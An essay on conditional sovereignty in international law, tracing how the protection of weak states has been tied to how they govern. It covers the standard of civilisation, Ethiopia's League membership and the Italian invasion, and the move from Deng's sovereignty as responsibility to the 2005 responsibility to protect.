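# Conditional Sovereignty: Making the Protection of Weak States Depend on How They Govern

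## What sovereignty protects and what makes it conditional

Sovereignty is a state's legal standing as the highest authority inside its territory and the equal of every other state. Conditional sovereignty is any arrangement that makes part of that standing depend on meeting a standard of conduct or capacity. That part may be recognition by other states, immunity from intervention, or the authority to govern. Under the law that took shape after 1945, a recognised state kept all three however badly its government ruled. From the 1990s, scholars, governments and UN bodies proposed exceptions, some only for mass killing and others for ordinary misrule as well. These exceptions matter most to weak states, which have little besides law to keep stronger states out.

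A recognised state can be very weak. In the late 1990s, Sierra Leone's government took in less than a tenth of the revenue of Palo Alto, a Californian city of 59,000 people (Krasner 2004, *The Hole in the Whole*). Yet Sierra Leone had one vote in the UN General Assembly, the same as the United States, and could sign treaties in its own name.

### Three elements that can come apart

Krasner divides sovereignty into three elements. International legal sovereignty is recognition by other states as an independent state, with the right to make treaties and join international bodies. Westphalian sovereignty is freedom from outside interference in a state's internal authority. Krasner prefers to call it "Vattelian", after Emmerich de Vattel, who set out the principle a century after the 1648 Peace of Westphalia. Domestic sovereignty is how far a government controls and serves its territory. The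 first two come with rules for other states, which must recognise independent territories and stay out of their internal affairs. Domestic sovereignty comes with no rule, only a hope that governments will provide security, prosperity and justice. Conditional sovereignty attaches consequences to whether governments provide these things, which the older law did not.

Recognition brings practical benefits. Krasner (1997), in *Pervasive Not Perverse*, called it a "ticket of admission". A recognised state's diplomats have immunity from civil and criminal actions abroad. Foreign courts will not judge what its government does within its own territory, a principle the US Supreme Court stated in 1897. Recognition can also strengthen a government at home by showing its people that the outside world accepts it.

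Non-intervention was valuable to weak states, and they argued for it. Its strongest advocates in the nineteenth century were the Latin American states, which were weak by the standards of the day. Two Argentine jurists, Carlos Calvo and Luis María Drago, developed doctrines meant to discredit the European practice of sending warships to collect debts. According to *Rethinking the sovereign state model* (Krasner, 2001), the United States did not formally accept the principle of non-intervention until the 1930s.

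In the same article Krasner described sovereignty as "a basket of goods that do not necessarily go together", with Somalia as one of the examples. In the late 1990s Somalia was a failed state that could not regulate its own borders, yet it kept its international recognition, and its Westphalian sovereignty could survive as long as no outsider tried to reshape its authority structures. Somaliland, in the north-west, declared independence in 1991 after the central government collapsed, but no UN member recognised it for 34 years. According to *Somaliland* (Saxafi Media, 2026), the territory has its own government, competitive elections and independent security institutions. The outlet is sympathetic to Somaliland's cause, but the contrast with Somalia in the 1990s does not depend on the details.

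Israel recognised Somaliland on 26 December 2025. It argued that Somaliland met the criteria of the Montevideo Convention, the 1933 treaty that defines a state by its population, territory, government and capacity for foreign relations, according to Opinio Juris' *Two Distinct Legal Regimes of State Recognition* (2026). Somalia, the African Union and twenty-one Arab, Islamic and African states rejected the recognition because it breached Somalia's territorial integrity, an objection that does not depend on which side governs better. Israel's decision, too, probably had more to do with strategy than with how well Somaliland is governed. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu presented it as in the spirit of the Abraham Accords, Israel's agreements with Arab states, according to Dawan Africa's *AU calls for revocation of Israel's Somaliland recognition* (2026).

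Israel and Somaliland later exchanged ambassadors, but a Somali minister said that no broad wave of recognition had followed (allAfrica, *Somalia Urges Arab States to Block Wider Recognition of Somaliland*, 2026). In November 2026 the United States restated its view that Somalia's sovereignty includes Somaliland (Garowe Online, *U.S. Reaffirms Recognition of Somalia’s Sovereignty, Including Somaliland*, 2026). The same month, Ncube's *Israel Vote Clouds Somaliland Recognition* (2026) cited Israeli media reports that Somaliland feared losing Israel's recognition, the only one it has, after Israel's October election, though unnamed Israeli figures dismissed that fear.

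### The unconditional rule after 1945

Article 2(1) of the United Nations Charter of 1945 bases the organisation on "the sovereign equality of all its Members". Article 2(4) bars members from threatening or using force against the territorial integrity or political independence of any state. Article 2(7) denies the UN itself authority to intervene in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state", with an exception for enforcement measures under Chapter VII, through which the Security Council responds to threats to the peace, breaches of the peace and acts of aggression. None of the three provisions mentions how well a state is governed.

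Colonial powers had long argued that subject peoples were not yet ready to rule themselves. The UN General Assembly (1960) rejected this argument in Resolution 1514, declaring that a lack of political, economic, social or educational preparedness "should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence". In paragraph 5, it called for the transfer of all powers to the remaining dependent territories "without any conditions or reservations". A new state therefore did not have to show that it could govern before receiving the Charter's protection.

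Ten years later the Assembly adopted the Friendly Relations Declaration, which appears in the UN General Assembly's *Resolutions Adopted on the Reports of the Sixth Committee* (1970). It denies every state and group of states the right to intervene in another's affairs "for any reason whatever", which is broad enough to rule out bad government as a reason. It also gives each state an inalienable right to choose its political, economic, social and cultural systems. But a clause in the passage on self-determination protects the territorial integrity of states that have "a government representing the whole people", without distinction as to race, creed or colour. Supporters of secession have read this to mean that a state loses this protection if its government excludes part of its people. The clause does not say that, and the next sentence tells all states not to disrupt the unity of any other.

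The International Court of Justice applied these principles in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). The United States had trained, armed and equipped the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. The case also concerned the mining of Nicaraguan ports and the destruction of oil installations. The US Congress had found that Nicaragua was breaking its promises on democracy and human rights and moving towards a "totalitarian Communist dictatorship".

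The Court defined unlawful intervention as the use of coercion on a matter that a state may decide freely, such as its choice of political system. It found that recent practice had not created a new right to support an opposition whose cause seemed morally worthy, because the governments that backed foreign rebels had not claimed a legal right to do so. Even the United States' only legal defence was collective self-defence, that is, helping another state (El Salvador) against an armed attack.

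On the character of the Nicaraguan government, the Court held that a state's adherence to a particular doctrine breaks no rule of customary law, and that to decide otherwise "would make nonsense of the fundamental principle of State sovereignty". The Court was more guarded on human rights. It said that Nicaragua could not violate them with impunity, but that the remedy lay in the monitoring arrangements of the human rights treaties. It added that force was not an appropriate way to secure respect for rights, and that mining ports was incompatible with a humanitarian aim.

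### Why a broken rule can still protect

Governments have broken the rule of non-intervention throughout its history. Krasner cites the political scientist John Owen, who counted 198 forcible interventions to change another state's regime between 1555 and 2000. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968, and the United States sent troops to the Dominican Republic in 1965 and Grenada in 1983. Krasner calls this organised hypocrisy, meaning that a norm lasts for centuries while the people who profess it regularly violate it. He doubts that a coherent body of law can develop among states, because their power is unequal and no final authority settles their disputes. He thinks an arrangement lasts only if it is a self-enforcing equilibrium, in which each party able to break it expects to be worse off if it does.

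The Court drew a different conclusion from the same kind of record, which was that a customary rule does not need perfect obedience. When a government breaks the rule but defends itself by pleading an exception within the rule, its plea confirms the rule. In practice, a government that pleads self-defence has to point to an armed attack, and the state under attack must itself have declared that it was attacked. Other governments and judges can test both claims. If bad government were a lawful ground for intervention, a powerful state could invoke it against many weak ones at almost any time, and would usually be right about the facts. The Court had warned in an earlier case, over a British minesweeping operation in Albanian waters, that a right of intervention "would be reserved for the most powerful States", and it repeated the warning in 1986.

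It is hard to say how much protection this provides. Owen's count includes only interventions that happened, not those a government considered and dropped, and most of the period it covers is before 1945. The case for the rule is that it leaves interveners fewer excuses and gives third states common ground for opposing them. It has not stopped great powers that believed their security was at stake.

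### Where conditions could enter

Post-1945 law still allowed conditions on sovereignty if they arose in certain ways, such as through a state's consent. In *Nicaragua*, the Court accepted that a state could bind itself by treaty on a domestic question, even the holding of free elections, because a sovereign state may accept limits on its sovereignty. It found that Nicaragua had made only a political pledge to the Organization of American States. Even if the pledge had been binding, monitoring it would have been the organization's role. The United States could not have appointed itself enforcer, and no one could have used force to make Nicaragua comply.

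Governments can also make sovereignty conditional through recognition, which Krasner describes as a political act whose criteria they have never applied consistently. On the standard legal view, withholding recognition or cutting off aid is not intervention, because neither is forcible. Weaker states have long pressed for a broader definition, and the Friendly Relations Declaration condemns economic and political coercion. The Security Council can also override domestic jurisdiction under Chapter VII if it finds a threat to the peace, and the Charter leaves that finding to the Council.

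Although these arrangements arise in such different ways, each can be described by answering the same five questions: what is protected, what standard the state must meet, who judges whether it has met it, what happens if it fails, and how it regains its standing.

The UN Charter's membership rules can serve as a first example of conditional protection. They protect a state's seat in the UN. To be admitted, a state must be "peace-loving", accept the Charter's obligations, and be able and willing to carry them out. The General Assembly decides on admission, suspension and expulsion, in each case on the Security Council's recommendation. It may suspend a member's rights if the Council has taken enforcement action against that member, and it may expel a member that persistently violates the Charter's principles. The Council can restore suspended rights. The Charter provides no way for an expelled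 state to return, so such a state would presumably have to apply again.

The standard for expulsion from the UN is the same for every member, but each of the Security Council's five permanent members can block its own expulsion, because expulsion requires a Council recommendation that all five must agree to. The Charter principles that a member must not violate deal mainly with its conduct towards other states and the UN, and cover little of how it treats its own people.

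Membership also shows the difference between an entry condition, which a state must meet to obtain a status, and a continuing condition, which it must meet to keep it. An entry condition can be light in practice. For example, the Security Council recommended Nigeria for membership on 7 October 1960, and the Assembly admitted it the same day. Even a demanding entry condition gives whoever judges the state leverage only until admission. Krasner observes that leaders of would-be states have promised to protect minorities to win recognition, then ignored the promise unless it had enough support at home, because recognition "cannot easily be withdrawn".

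A continuing condition maintains pressure on the weaker party to comply, but it also endangers that party more than an entry test does, because its standing stays open to review for as long as the condition lasts. Some arrangements combine entry tests with continuing conditions. Earned sovereignty, for example, transfers powers to a territory in stages and sets a new entry test at each stage.

The modern doctrines differ in what they put at risk. Under sovereignty as responsibility, the view that a state's authority rests on its duty to protect its population, a government that fails in that duty is exposed to intervention, but the state continues to exist. Under shared sovereignty, a recognised government keeps its flag and UN seat but lets outsiders exercise some domestic authority for an indefinite period. Neotrusteeship puts a whole territory under the temporary rule or close control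 of foreign states and international bodies. Conditional recognition applies to states that do not yet have full standing, while withdrawal of recognition would take that standing away from states that have it. The table gives the usual form of each doctrine, though individual proposals vary.

| Doctrine | What is at risk | Standard | Who judges | What follows from failure | How standing returns |
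|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty as responsibility | Immunity from intervention | Protecting the population; in the UN's 2005 version, from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity | The Security Council, in the UN's version | Outside pressure, and force as a last resort | No set procedure |
| Conditional recognition | A new state's entry into international legal sovereignty | Stated political standards, such as minority rights | Each recognising state, alone or in a group | Other states withhold recognition | The applicant accepts or meets the standard |
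| Shared sovereignty | Control of some domestic functions | Adequate government in the fields the agreement covers | The government and its outside partner, when they make the agreement | Outsiders exercise authority in those fields | The agreement ends or the parties change it |
| Neotrusteeship | Authority to govern the territory | Capacity for self-government | The administering states and bodies, usually under an international mandate | Outside rule begins or continues | Administrators hand over power in stages or at once |
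| Withdrawal of recognition | International legal sovereignty itself | A minimum of control or decent conduct | Other states or an international body, depending on the proposal | Loss of some or all of the rights of a recognised state | Fresh recognition after improvement |

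## Conditions set for weaker states before 1945

Before 1945, stronger states regularly made the standing of weaker ones depend on how they governed. European governments judged whether non-European states were "civilised" enough to belong fully to international society. They demanded protection for minorities before recognising new Balkan states, and after the First World War they put conquered territories under supervision until the inhabitants were supposedly ready to govern themselves. All three practices are relevant to Ethiopia, which joined the League of Nations in 1923 and lost its independence to Italy in 1936.

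### The standard of civilisation

In the nineteenth century, European governments and legal writers distinguished a "family of nations", whose members had full rights under international law, from the rest of the world. Scholars call the tests for membership the standard of civilisation. According to Donaldson's *The League of Nations, Ethiopia, and the Making of States*, these tests were both cultural and administrative. Christianity and European customs counted, but a government also had to control its whole territory, run courts that met European expectations, protect foreigners and their property, and keep its international obligations. The European powers were the main judges of whether a state qualified.

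A country that failed the tests still had some legal standing, and European governments signed treaties with rulers they did not treat as equals. But it usually lost authority over foreigners on its soil. European powers claimed extraterritorial jurisdiction, the right to keep their nationals out of the ordinary local courts. The country also had little say in agreements the powers made about it, and it risked becoming a protectorate or a colony.

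Ethiopia had an ancient Christian church and an army that defeated Italy at Adwa in 1896. Italy had been trying to enforce a protectorate that it claimed under an ambiguous treaty, and after the battle it recognised Ethiopia's independence. The European powers still claimed jurisdiction over their nationals there. In 1906 Britain, France and Italy agreed to preserve Ethiopia's integrity, and to safeguard their own interests in it if its political order broke down. They had asked Emperor Menelik II to consent to the draft, but he only acknowledged receiving it, and they signed a week later, according to *Documents Relating to the Italo-Ethiopian Conflict* (Canada, Secretary of State for External Affairs, 1936).

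The three powers also agreed to supervise arms imports into the region. This made one of the tests harder to pass, because the emperor needed weapons to control provincial rulers and stop slave-raiding. British officials doubted that his government could keep order but feared what would happen if France sold it more rifles, the kind of argument Donaldson calls circular.

### Minority rights as a price of recognition

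In the Balkans, the major powers recognized states only if they accepted minority rights. Krasner traces the practice from Greece in 1832, through Romania, Bulgaria, Montenegro and Serbia, to Albania in 1913 and Turkey after the First World War. Humanitarian feeling played a part. Anger at Turkish repression in Bulgaria helped return William Gladstone as British prime minister in 1880, and Jewish groups in western Europe and the United States pressed their governments to act on Romania's antisemitic policies. But Krasner thinks fear mattered more, because ethnic conflict in the Balkans kept drawing in Russia, Britain and Austria-Hungary.

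After the First World War about thirty-three countries accepted minority provisions, but the main victors accepted no such duties at home. A few of the provisions were very specific. Poland could not hold votes on a Saturday, the Jewish Sabbath, and had to provide bilingual education in areas with many minority children. The League set up a minorities bureau, and disputes could go to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice.

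Krasner concludes that attempts to secure minority rights through recognition have "rarely achieved their objective". He names only two of the countries involved after 1918 as real supporters of minority rights. Hungary had few minorities and many Hungarians living abroad, while Czechoslovakia had a large German minority but was committed to democratic practices.

His evidence consists of historical cases, and he acknowledges that nobody has a complete data set for testing explanations. He contrasts the Balkan cases with the religious toleration clauses of the 1648 Peace of Westphalia, which also limited what rulers could do at home but largely held. Few of those rulers believed in toleration, but religious conflict threatened their own states. The Balkan governments had no comparable interest in protecting minorities.

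### Mandates and trusteeship

In Article 22 of the League Covenant, the victors of the First World War created the mandates system for Germany's colonies and the Arab lands of the Ottoman Empire, whose inhabitants they regarded as not yet able to stand by themselves in the modern world. Each territory went to a "mandatory" power, such as Britain or France, which was to govern or advise it on the League's behalf.

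League of Nations mandates fell into three classes. Class A covered Arab territories such as Iraq and Syria, which the Covenant provisionally recognised as independent nations, subject to a mandatory power's advice and assistance until they could stand alone. Class B covered most of Germany's African colonies, which the mandatory power ruled directly but with duties such as suppressing the slave trade. Class C covered South West Africa and some Pacific islands, which the mandatory power could administer as part of its own territory.

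Mandatory powers reported to the League every year, and the League Council decided when a territory was ready for independence. The inhabitants could send petitions but had no vote on the decision. Iraq was the only mandate to become independent and join the League by this route, in 1932. Donaldson notes that the conditions the League devised in the 1930s for ending a mandate were much more demanding than those Ethiopia, which had not been under supervision, had met to become a member, although the League did not apply them strictly.

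After the Second World War the United Nations replaced the mandates with trust territories, overseen by a Trusteeship Council. The UN Charter excluded member states from the trusteeship system, so the UN could not use it to take over a badly governed member. The Council suspended its work in 1994, after Palau, the last trust territory, became independent.

Trusteeship had moral as well as imperial roots. Lang (2004), reviewing William Bain's *Between Anarchy and Society*, follows Bain in tracing the idea to Edmund Burke, who attacked the East India Company for ruling Indians without regard to their welfare. The British anti-slavery movement later added the aim of atoning for the slave trade. Bain still condemns trusteeship because he thinks that ruling people for their own good, whatever benefits it brings, is incompatible with respecting them as human beings.

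### Ethiopia joins the League

Ras Tafari, Ethiopia's regent and later Emperor Haile Selassie, applied for League membership in August 1923. He hoped membership would confirm Ethiopia's status and protect it from its colonial neighbours. He also wanted to forestall British anti-slavery campaigners, who wanted the League to supervise Ethiopia through something like a mandate. The campaigners had a real grievance, since slave-raiding had devastated whole regions. One British consul remarked that if Ethiopia accused the powers of bullying it because they were strong, the peoples it had conquered could say the same of Ethiopia.

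Under the Covenant, a state applying to join the League had to be "fully self-governing" and give effective guarantees that it meant to observe its international obligations. League delegates also used a questionnaire, proposed by the French delegate Viviani, which covered recognition, stability of government, frontiers and past conduct. The scholar Gerrit Gong regards the questionnaire as a codified standard of civilisation. Donaldson disagrees, pointing out that it dealt less with internal government than the nineteenth-century tests did.

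A subcommittee of seven countries found that Ethiopia was fully self-governing, but could not determine how far the central government controlled the more remote provinces. The Australian delegate argued that there were degrees of civilisation, citing the three classes of mandate. Others replied that such a classification could revive prejudices of race and colour. The British foreign secretary privately worried that "if Abyssinia is admitted there will be no future ground for excluding anybody".

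In the end, delegates reasoned that even if Ethiopia could not yet meet its engagements, membership would help its government do so. France supported the application to protect its trade through Djibouti. Italy was reluctant but changed its position partly because it needed French support in another dispute. The Assembly admitted Ethiopia unanimously.

Before joining the League of Nations, Ethiopia had to sign a declaration, whose text appears in Hansard, the record of debates in the British Parliament. Ethiopia promised to work for the complete suppression of slavery and to follow existing rules on arms imports. It also agreed to give the League Council any information the Council required on these matters, and to "take into consideration" the Council's recommendations. The declaration set a continuing standard and made the Council the judge of whether Ethiopia met it, but specified no penalty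 for failure, such as loss of membership.

League membership helped Ethiopia somewhat. In 1925 Britain and Italy agreed to support each other's demands for a dam concession at Lake Tana and a railway across the country. Ras Tafari protested to the League, and both governments had to state publicly that Ethiopia was free to refuse. The League Council never made a recommendation on slavery. Donaldson attributes this to rivalry among the European powers and to how little anyone at the League knew about reforming a state like Ethiopia.

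### Italy's case in 1935

In December 1934, Italian and Ethiopian troops clashed at the wells of Walwal, which both countries claimed. Ethiopia asked for arbitration under a 1928 treaty of friendship with Italy. Italy first demanded apologies and compensation, then accepted arbitration while sending troops to its East African colonies. On 3 September 1935, the arbitrators unanimously held neither government responsible for the clash.

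The next day, Italy presented the League Council with a long memorandum on conditions in Ethiopia. It complained of raids across the frontiers, slavery, arms trafficking, and internal disorder that endangered foreigners and Italy's economic interests. As Canada's Secretary of State for External Affairs records the argument, Italy's reasoning ran as follows:

1. The Covenant's guarantees are the counterpart of its obligations, because "rights involve duties".
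2. A state can join the League only if it meets certain fundamental conditions, including a stable government, an effective administration and well-defined frontiers. It therefore cannot remain a member if it stops meeting them.
3. Ethiopia did not meet these conditions, and had also broken its special undertakings on slavery and arms.
4. Ethiopia could therefore no longer claim equality with other members, and Italy was free to protect its colonies and interests as it saw fit.

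The second step turned a condition for entry into a continuing one. The fourth step let Italy act on its own judgement of whether Ethiopia had met that condition. The Covenant allowed the Council to expel a member that had violated its terms, but the Council never voted to expel Ethiopia.

Some people outside Italy found the argument persuasive. In the House of Commons that summer, Sir William Davison asked whether Ethiopia had forfeited its rights as a League member by failing to abolish slavery. The foreign secretary, Sir Samuel Hoare, answered that any complaint should go to the League, because responsibility in the matter was collective.

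### The League's answer

The Council first looked for a compromise. A five-member committee proposed a plan under which foreign specialists would reorganise Ethiopia's police, and foreign advisers would oversee its finances, justice, education and other services. The Council would appoint the principal advisers with the emperor's agreement and receive yearly reports, and it could review the plan after five years. Britain and France added that they would recognise Italy's special interest in Ethiopia's economic development.

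Ethiopia accepted the plan as a basis for negotiation but insisted that nothing could take effect without its consent. Italy rejected it. Its delegate objected that the plan left the army under the Ethiopian government's control, and said that something closer to a mandate would have been more promising.

A second committee, made up of every Council member except the two parties, then considered Italy's charges. It did not deny that Ethiopia had serious problems, and found that "comparatively little real progress" had been made towards abolishing slavery, though the emperor had done what he could. It noted that Britain and France had also suffered the frontier raids and settled them through diplomacy. It found no reason to believe that Ethiopia had deliberately or systematically broken the main rules on arms.

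The committee pointed out that governments had known about Ethiopia's disorder when they admitted the country in 1923, and that it was now better organised. Italy's delegate, Baron Aloisi, replied that if little had changed since 1923, Ethiopia had not kept the promises on which it was admitted. That was a fair point about slavery. But the committee had also held that only the Council could examine a breach of those promises and make recommendations, and Italy had never brought its complaints to the League before September 1935.

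Italian troops crossed the frontier on 3 October. Four days later the Council found that Italy had gone to war in breach of Article 12 of the Covenant, which required members to try peaceful settlement first. The Assembly agreed, with Italy, Austria and Hungary dissenting. Economic sanctions took effect on 18 November, according to TWL Ethiopia's *A History of Early Twentieth Century Ethiopia*. They included an arms embargo and a ban on imports from Italy, but the League never cut off Italy's oil. Donaldson blames the weakness of the sanctions on Britain and France, which were trying to placate Italy. Italy completed its conquest in May 1936, and by 1938 Britain and France had recognised its sovereignty over Ethiopia.

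### How much the undertakings mattered

Ethiopia's record on slavery probably did not cause the war. Italy had tried to subdue the country in the 1890s, long before Ethiopia gave any undertakings. At talks in Paris in August 1935, Italy asked Britain and France to recognise its political and economic predominance in Ethiopia, and in September it claimed a right to territory linking its colonies of Eritrea and Somaliland. It had also been sending troops for months before it raised slavery at the League. The undertakings were more useful to Italy as a justification, since they let it blame its conquest of a fellow League member on Ethiopia's own failures.

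Scholars disagree about how the conditions of 1923 affected Ethiopia's standing. Rose Parfitt, whom Donaldson quotes, argues that the special obligations left the country "both sovereign and less-than-sovereign". In an earlier article, *Empire des Nègres Blancs* (2011), Parfitt goes further and suggests that the annexation may have resulted from actions that were lawful at the time. This suggestion is hard to reconcile with the Council's finding that Italy broke Article 12. It fits better with the committee's plan for foreign advisers, because in that plan the League itself was prepared to put much of a member's government under outside control.

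The political theorist Adom Getachew also sees admission as a form of subordination. In a passage quoted in Logan Cochrane's *Thought Provokers*, she calls Ethiopia's membership "mandation by other means", because the League obtained Ethiopia's consent to oversight designed to civilise it. She told In Motion Magazine's *Global Eyes* that the obligations of Ethiopia and Liberia, another African member, outweighed their rights. The standard on slavery was certainly uneven. British officials knew that slavery also existed in mandated territories and in other countries that might join the League, and Ethiopia's delegate told the Council that Italy had done no better against slavery in its own African colonies.

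Donaldson gives more weight to the protection that League membership gave. The League was willing to consider intrusive supervision of Ethiopia, but it refused to accept that a member's failings had cancelled its rights. The refusal did not stop Italy's invasion, but it may have helped Ethiopia afterwards, when Haile Selassie's appeal to the Assembly in 1936 won wide public support in Britain and the United States. Britain, by then at war with Italy, withdrew its recognition of Italian rule in November 1940. Ethiopia later became a founding member of the United Nations.

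The invasion also influenced later leaders of the campaign against colonial rule. Getachew (2019) recounts in *Worldmaking after Empire* that Kwame Nkrumah, the future leader of Ghana, heard the news on arriving in London and felt "as if the whole of London had suddenly declared war on me personally". Nkrumah's generation went on to establish a right to self-determination at the United Nations, notably in Resolution 1514.

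## Sovereignty as responsibility and the responsibility to protect

Nkrumah's generation won new states a right to be left alone. By the early 1990s, some African diplomats and politicians thought that governments were hiding behind this right while they neglected or attacked their own people. One of them was Francis Deng, a legal anthropologist and diplomat from Abyei, which Sudan and South Sudan both now claim. *Sovereignty as Responsibility* (Deng, Kimaro and colleagues, 1996) developed this complaint into a doctrine of the same name. In 2005, UN members adopted a much narrower version, the responsibility to protect (R2P), which covers only four crimes.

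### Deng's argument

The argument has five steps, which Deng spread over the 1996 book and several shorter pieces:

1. A government draws its authority from the people it governs. In a paper for the same project, quoted in An-Na'im's *State Accountability to Sovereignty of the Human Person* (2020), Deng wrote that "the will of the people" entitles rulers to uphold a nation's sovereignty.
2. People need a government to protect them and look after their welfare, so authority carries duties. The book's minimum standards included "basic health services, food, shelter, physical security", according to Getachew's *The limits of sovereignty as responsibility* (2018).
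3. A duty implies that somebody can call the government to account. Its own people can, and so can other states, because internal wars spill over borders and human rights standards are international.
4. The people whom a government neglects or persecutes most are the least able to hold it to account. Regional organisations must therefore step in, and after them the wider international community.
5. A government that keeps failing its people and refuses outside help loses some of its claim to be left alone.

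The fourth step is the most open to dispute. Deng wrote in Forced Migration Review's *In the vacuum of sovereignty* that only the international community has "the leverage and clout" to make governments do their duty. That may be true, but it does not show that outsiders will act for the people concerned, who have no more control over a foreign government than over their own. Deng's partial answer was to make help the normal response. He pointed out that many governments lack the means to protect their people even when they want to.

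The 1996 standard was also broad, covering conflict management, political stability, economic development and social welfare. Deng and colleagues graded governments by it, finding that South Africa in the 1990s and Ghana since 1980 had made impressive gains, while Rwanda, Somalia, Liberia, Nigeria and Sudan had failed. They wanted such standards to guide governments before a crisis rather than condemn them afterwards. Still, if failing on welfare could weaken a state's claim to non-intervention, many poor states would be exposed to intervention for bad government, a ground the International Court of Justice had rejected in 1986.

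### Displaced people and the colonial state

Deng applied the argument in his work on internal displacement. Internally displaced people have fled their homes because of war, persecution or disaster but have not crossed a border, so they do not count as refugees. The first count, in 1982, found 1.2 million of them, and by 1992 there were 24 million, according to Deng's *Divided Nations* (2007). In July 1992 the UN Secretary-General, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, made Deng his representative on the problem, a post Deng held until 2004. Interest in displacement had grown partly because Western governments saw less advantage in accepting refugees after the Cold War and hoped that helping people in their own countries would discourage them from seeking asylum.

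On his missions, Deng asked displaced people what message he should take to their leaders. In one Latin American country, they answered that the country's leaders were not theirs, and that the authorities treated them as criminals for being poor. An African prime minister told a UN official that "the food you give those people is killing my soldiers". Deng concluded that these displaced people fell into "vacuums of responsibility". Their own government disowned them and could invoke sovereignty to keep out foreign aid.

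Deng opened his meetings with governments by describing sovereignty as a duty to citizens before raising the needs of the displaced. He reports that no official replied that the government's irresponsibility was an internal matter. This is weak evidence that governments accepted the principle, since few officials would say that to a UN envoy, but the approach did get him a hearing. In 1998 he presented the Guiding Principles on Internal Displacement, which restated existing law as it applies to displaced people. He and his legal team left them non-binding, partly to avoid years of negotiation between states.

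Mares (2024), in *Recovering African contestation and innovation in global politics*, traces the idea further back, to Deng's studies of Sudan in the 1970s and 1980s. Deng's father was a chief of the Ngok Dinka whose power had grown with the approval of British administrators. Deng came to object to indirect rule, the British practice of governing through chiefs and supposedly ancient custom. It treated each people as separate and self-contained, and prepared none of them to run a modern state. When Sudanese officials replaced the British in about 800 administrative posts, southerners received four junior ones.

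Deng was just as critical of the governments that followed. In his account, Africa's new rulers kept the centralised colonial state, rewarded supporters from their own groups, and treated rival identities as threats to national unity. Sudan's northern leaders regarded the south's separate identity as a distortion left behind by the British. Deng thought the idea of the state as a closed community that owes outsiders no explanation was itself partly inherited from colonial rule. This history weakens the objection from Getachew and others that R2P is simply a Western imposition, but it leaves open how strong states will use the doctrine.

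### From Kosovo to the 2005 summit

Deng had worked mainly through persuasion and aid. The debate turned to force in 1999 because NATO bombed Yugoslavia, over its treatment of ethnic Albanians in Kosovo, without the Security Council's authorisation. That September, Kofi Annan, who had succeeded Boutros-Ghali as UN Secretary-General, put the dilemma to the General Assembly. He asked critics of the bombing whether a coalition willing to stop the 1994 genocide in Rwanda should have stood aside for lack of a Council mandate, and he asked supporters whether such actions would undermine the UN Charter and set dangerous precedents. In an essay the same month, he argued that states exist to serve their people and that individuals have a sovereignty of their own, by which he meant their fundamental freedoms. Many governments took this as an invitation for strong states to intervene.

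Canada responded by sponsoring the International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty (ICISS), which reported in December 2001. The commissioners wrote of a responsibility to protect rather than a right to intervene, so as to start from what the victims needed. Their core principle, which Deng reproduces, is that when a population is suffering serious harm from war, insurgency, repression or state failure, and the state is "unwilling or unable" to stop it, "the principle of non-interference yields to the international responsibility to protect".

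That principle covered every kind of response, including aid and sanctions. ICISS set a higher threshold for military force, requiring large-scale loss of life or large-scale ethnic cleansing that was happening or about to happen. The deaths could be deliberate or result from a state's neglect, incapacity or collapse.

Interveners then had to satisfy four precautionary criteria. Their main purpose had to be to halt or avert suffering. They needed good reason to think lesser measures would not work. They could use no more force than necessary, and they needed a reasonable prospect of success without doing more harm than inaction would. ICISS wanted the Security Council to authorise any intervention, and asked its permanent members not to use the veto unless their vital interests were at stake. If the Council failed to act, ICISS suggested turning to the General Assembly or regional organisations.

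Almost every government was sceptical at first. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, rejected the idea, and India and Malaysia feared that it was humanitarian intervention under a new name. *Sovereignty, Choice, and the Responsibility to Protect* (2009) adds that while developing countries worried about their territory, powerful states worried about their freedom to decide. John Bolton, the US ambassador to the UN, opposed any wording that would oblige the Council to intervene.

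Deng helped win over sceptical developing countries between 2002 and 2004. In the last days of the 2005 negotiations, officials held back the final draft so that nobody could reopen it. The General Assembly then adopted the United Nations' *2005 World Summit Outcome* (2005) without a vote. RFE/RL (2005) reported that Venezuela, Cuba and Belarus objected to how negotiators had settled the text. Supporters of R2P still describe the agreement as unanimous, which is true in the sense that no state blocked it.

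### What the 2005 text made conditional

The doctrine takes up two paragraphs of the United Nations' *Resolution adopted by the General Assembly*. In paragraph 138, each state accepts that it must protect the people living in it from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. In paragraph 139, the members first commit themselves to using diplomatic, humanitarian and other peaceful means. They then declare themselves ready to act together, promptly and firmly, through the Security Council if peaceful means are inadequate and "national authorities are manifestly failing to protect their populations" from the four crimes.

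A state's immunity from collective coercion became conditional. A state can lose it only over the four crimes, and only if the Council so decides. The Council acts "on a case-by-case basis", so it may also decline to act. Paragraph 139 gave the Council no new legal power, since it had already used Chapter VII in internal crises such as Somalia's in 1992. The change was political, because governments had now agreed in advance that mass atrocities were a proper matter for the Council. That made it harder for any of them to call such crimes a purely domestic affair.

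Recognition did not become conditional on governance, so a state whose government commits genocide keeps its UN seat, its borders and its power to make treaties. Poor governance, such as corruption, a stolen election or a collapsing health service, gives the Council no ground for coercion under paragraph 139 unless one of the four crimes is also involved. Paragraph 139 therefore omits most of the minimum standards of 1996, as well as the deaths from neglect or incapacity that ICISS had counted.

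The negotiators also left out the precautionary criteria and any alternative for when the Council is deadlocked. Some governments objected that criteria would limit the Council's freedom, and others that criteria might make intervention easier to justify. As a result, the text has a threshold for starting coercion but almost nothing about how to conduct it or when to stop.

Mares argues that the two paragraphs follow Deng rather than the advocates of armed intervention, because they stress prevention and promise to help states build their capacity. That is a fair description of most of the text, but Chapter VII allows military force. Deng was also less opposed to coercion than Mares suggests, writing in 2007 that in extreme circumstances "more assertive intervention may be imperative".

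### Whether a failing government forfeits its sovereignty

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni took the 1996 book to mean that governments which fail their people "forfeit their sovereignty", and that other states then have both a right and a duty to intervene. Deng quoted this passage in 2007 without disputing it. But much of his own writing supports a different view, in which a state that fails its people remains sovereign and still owes them protection. Other states gain a duty to help it and, in extreme cases, to protect its people directly. ICISS's core principle is closer to this view, because it sets aside non-interference but no other part of sovereignty.

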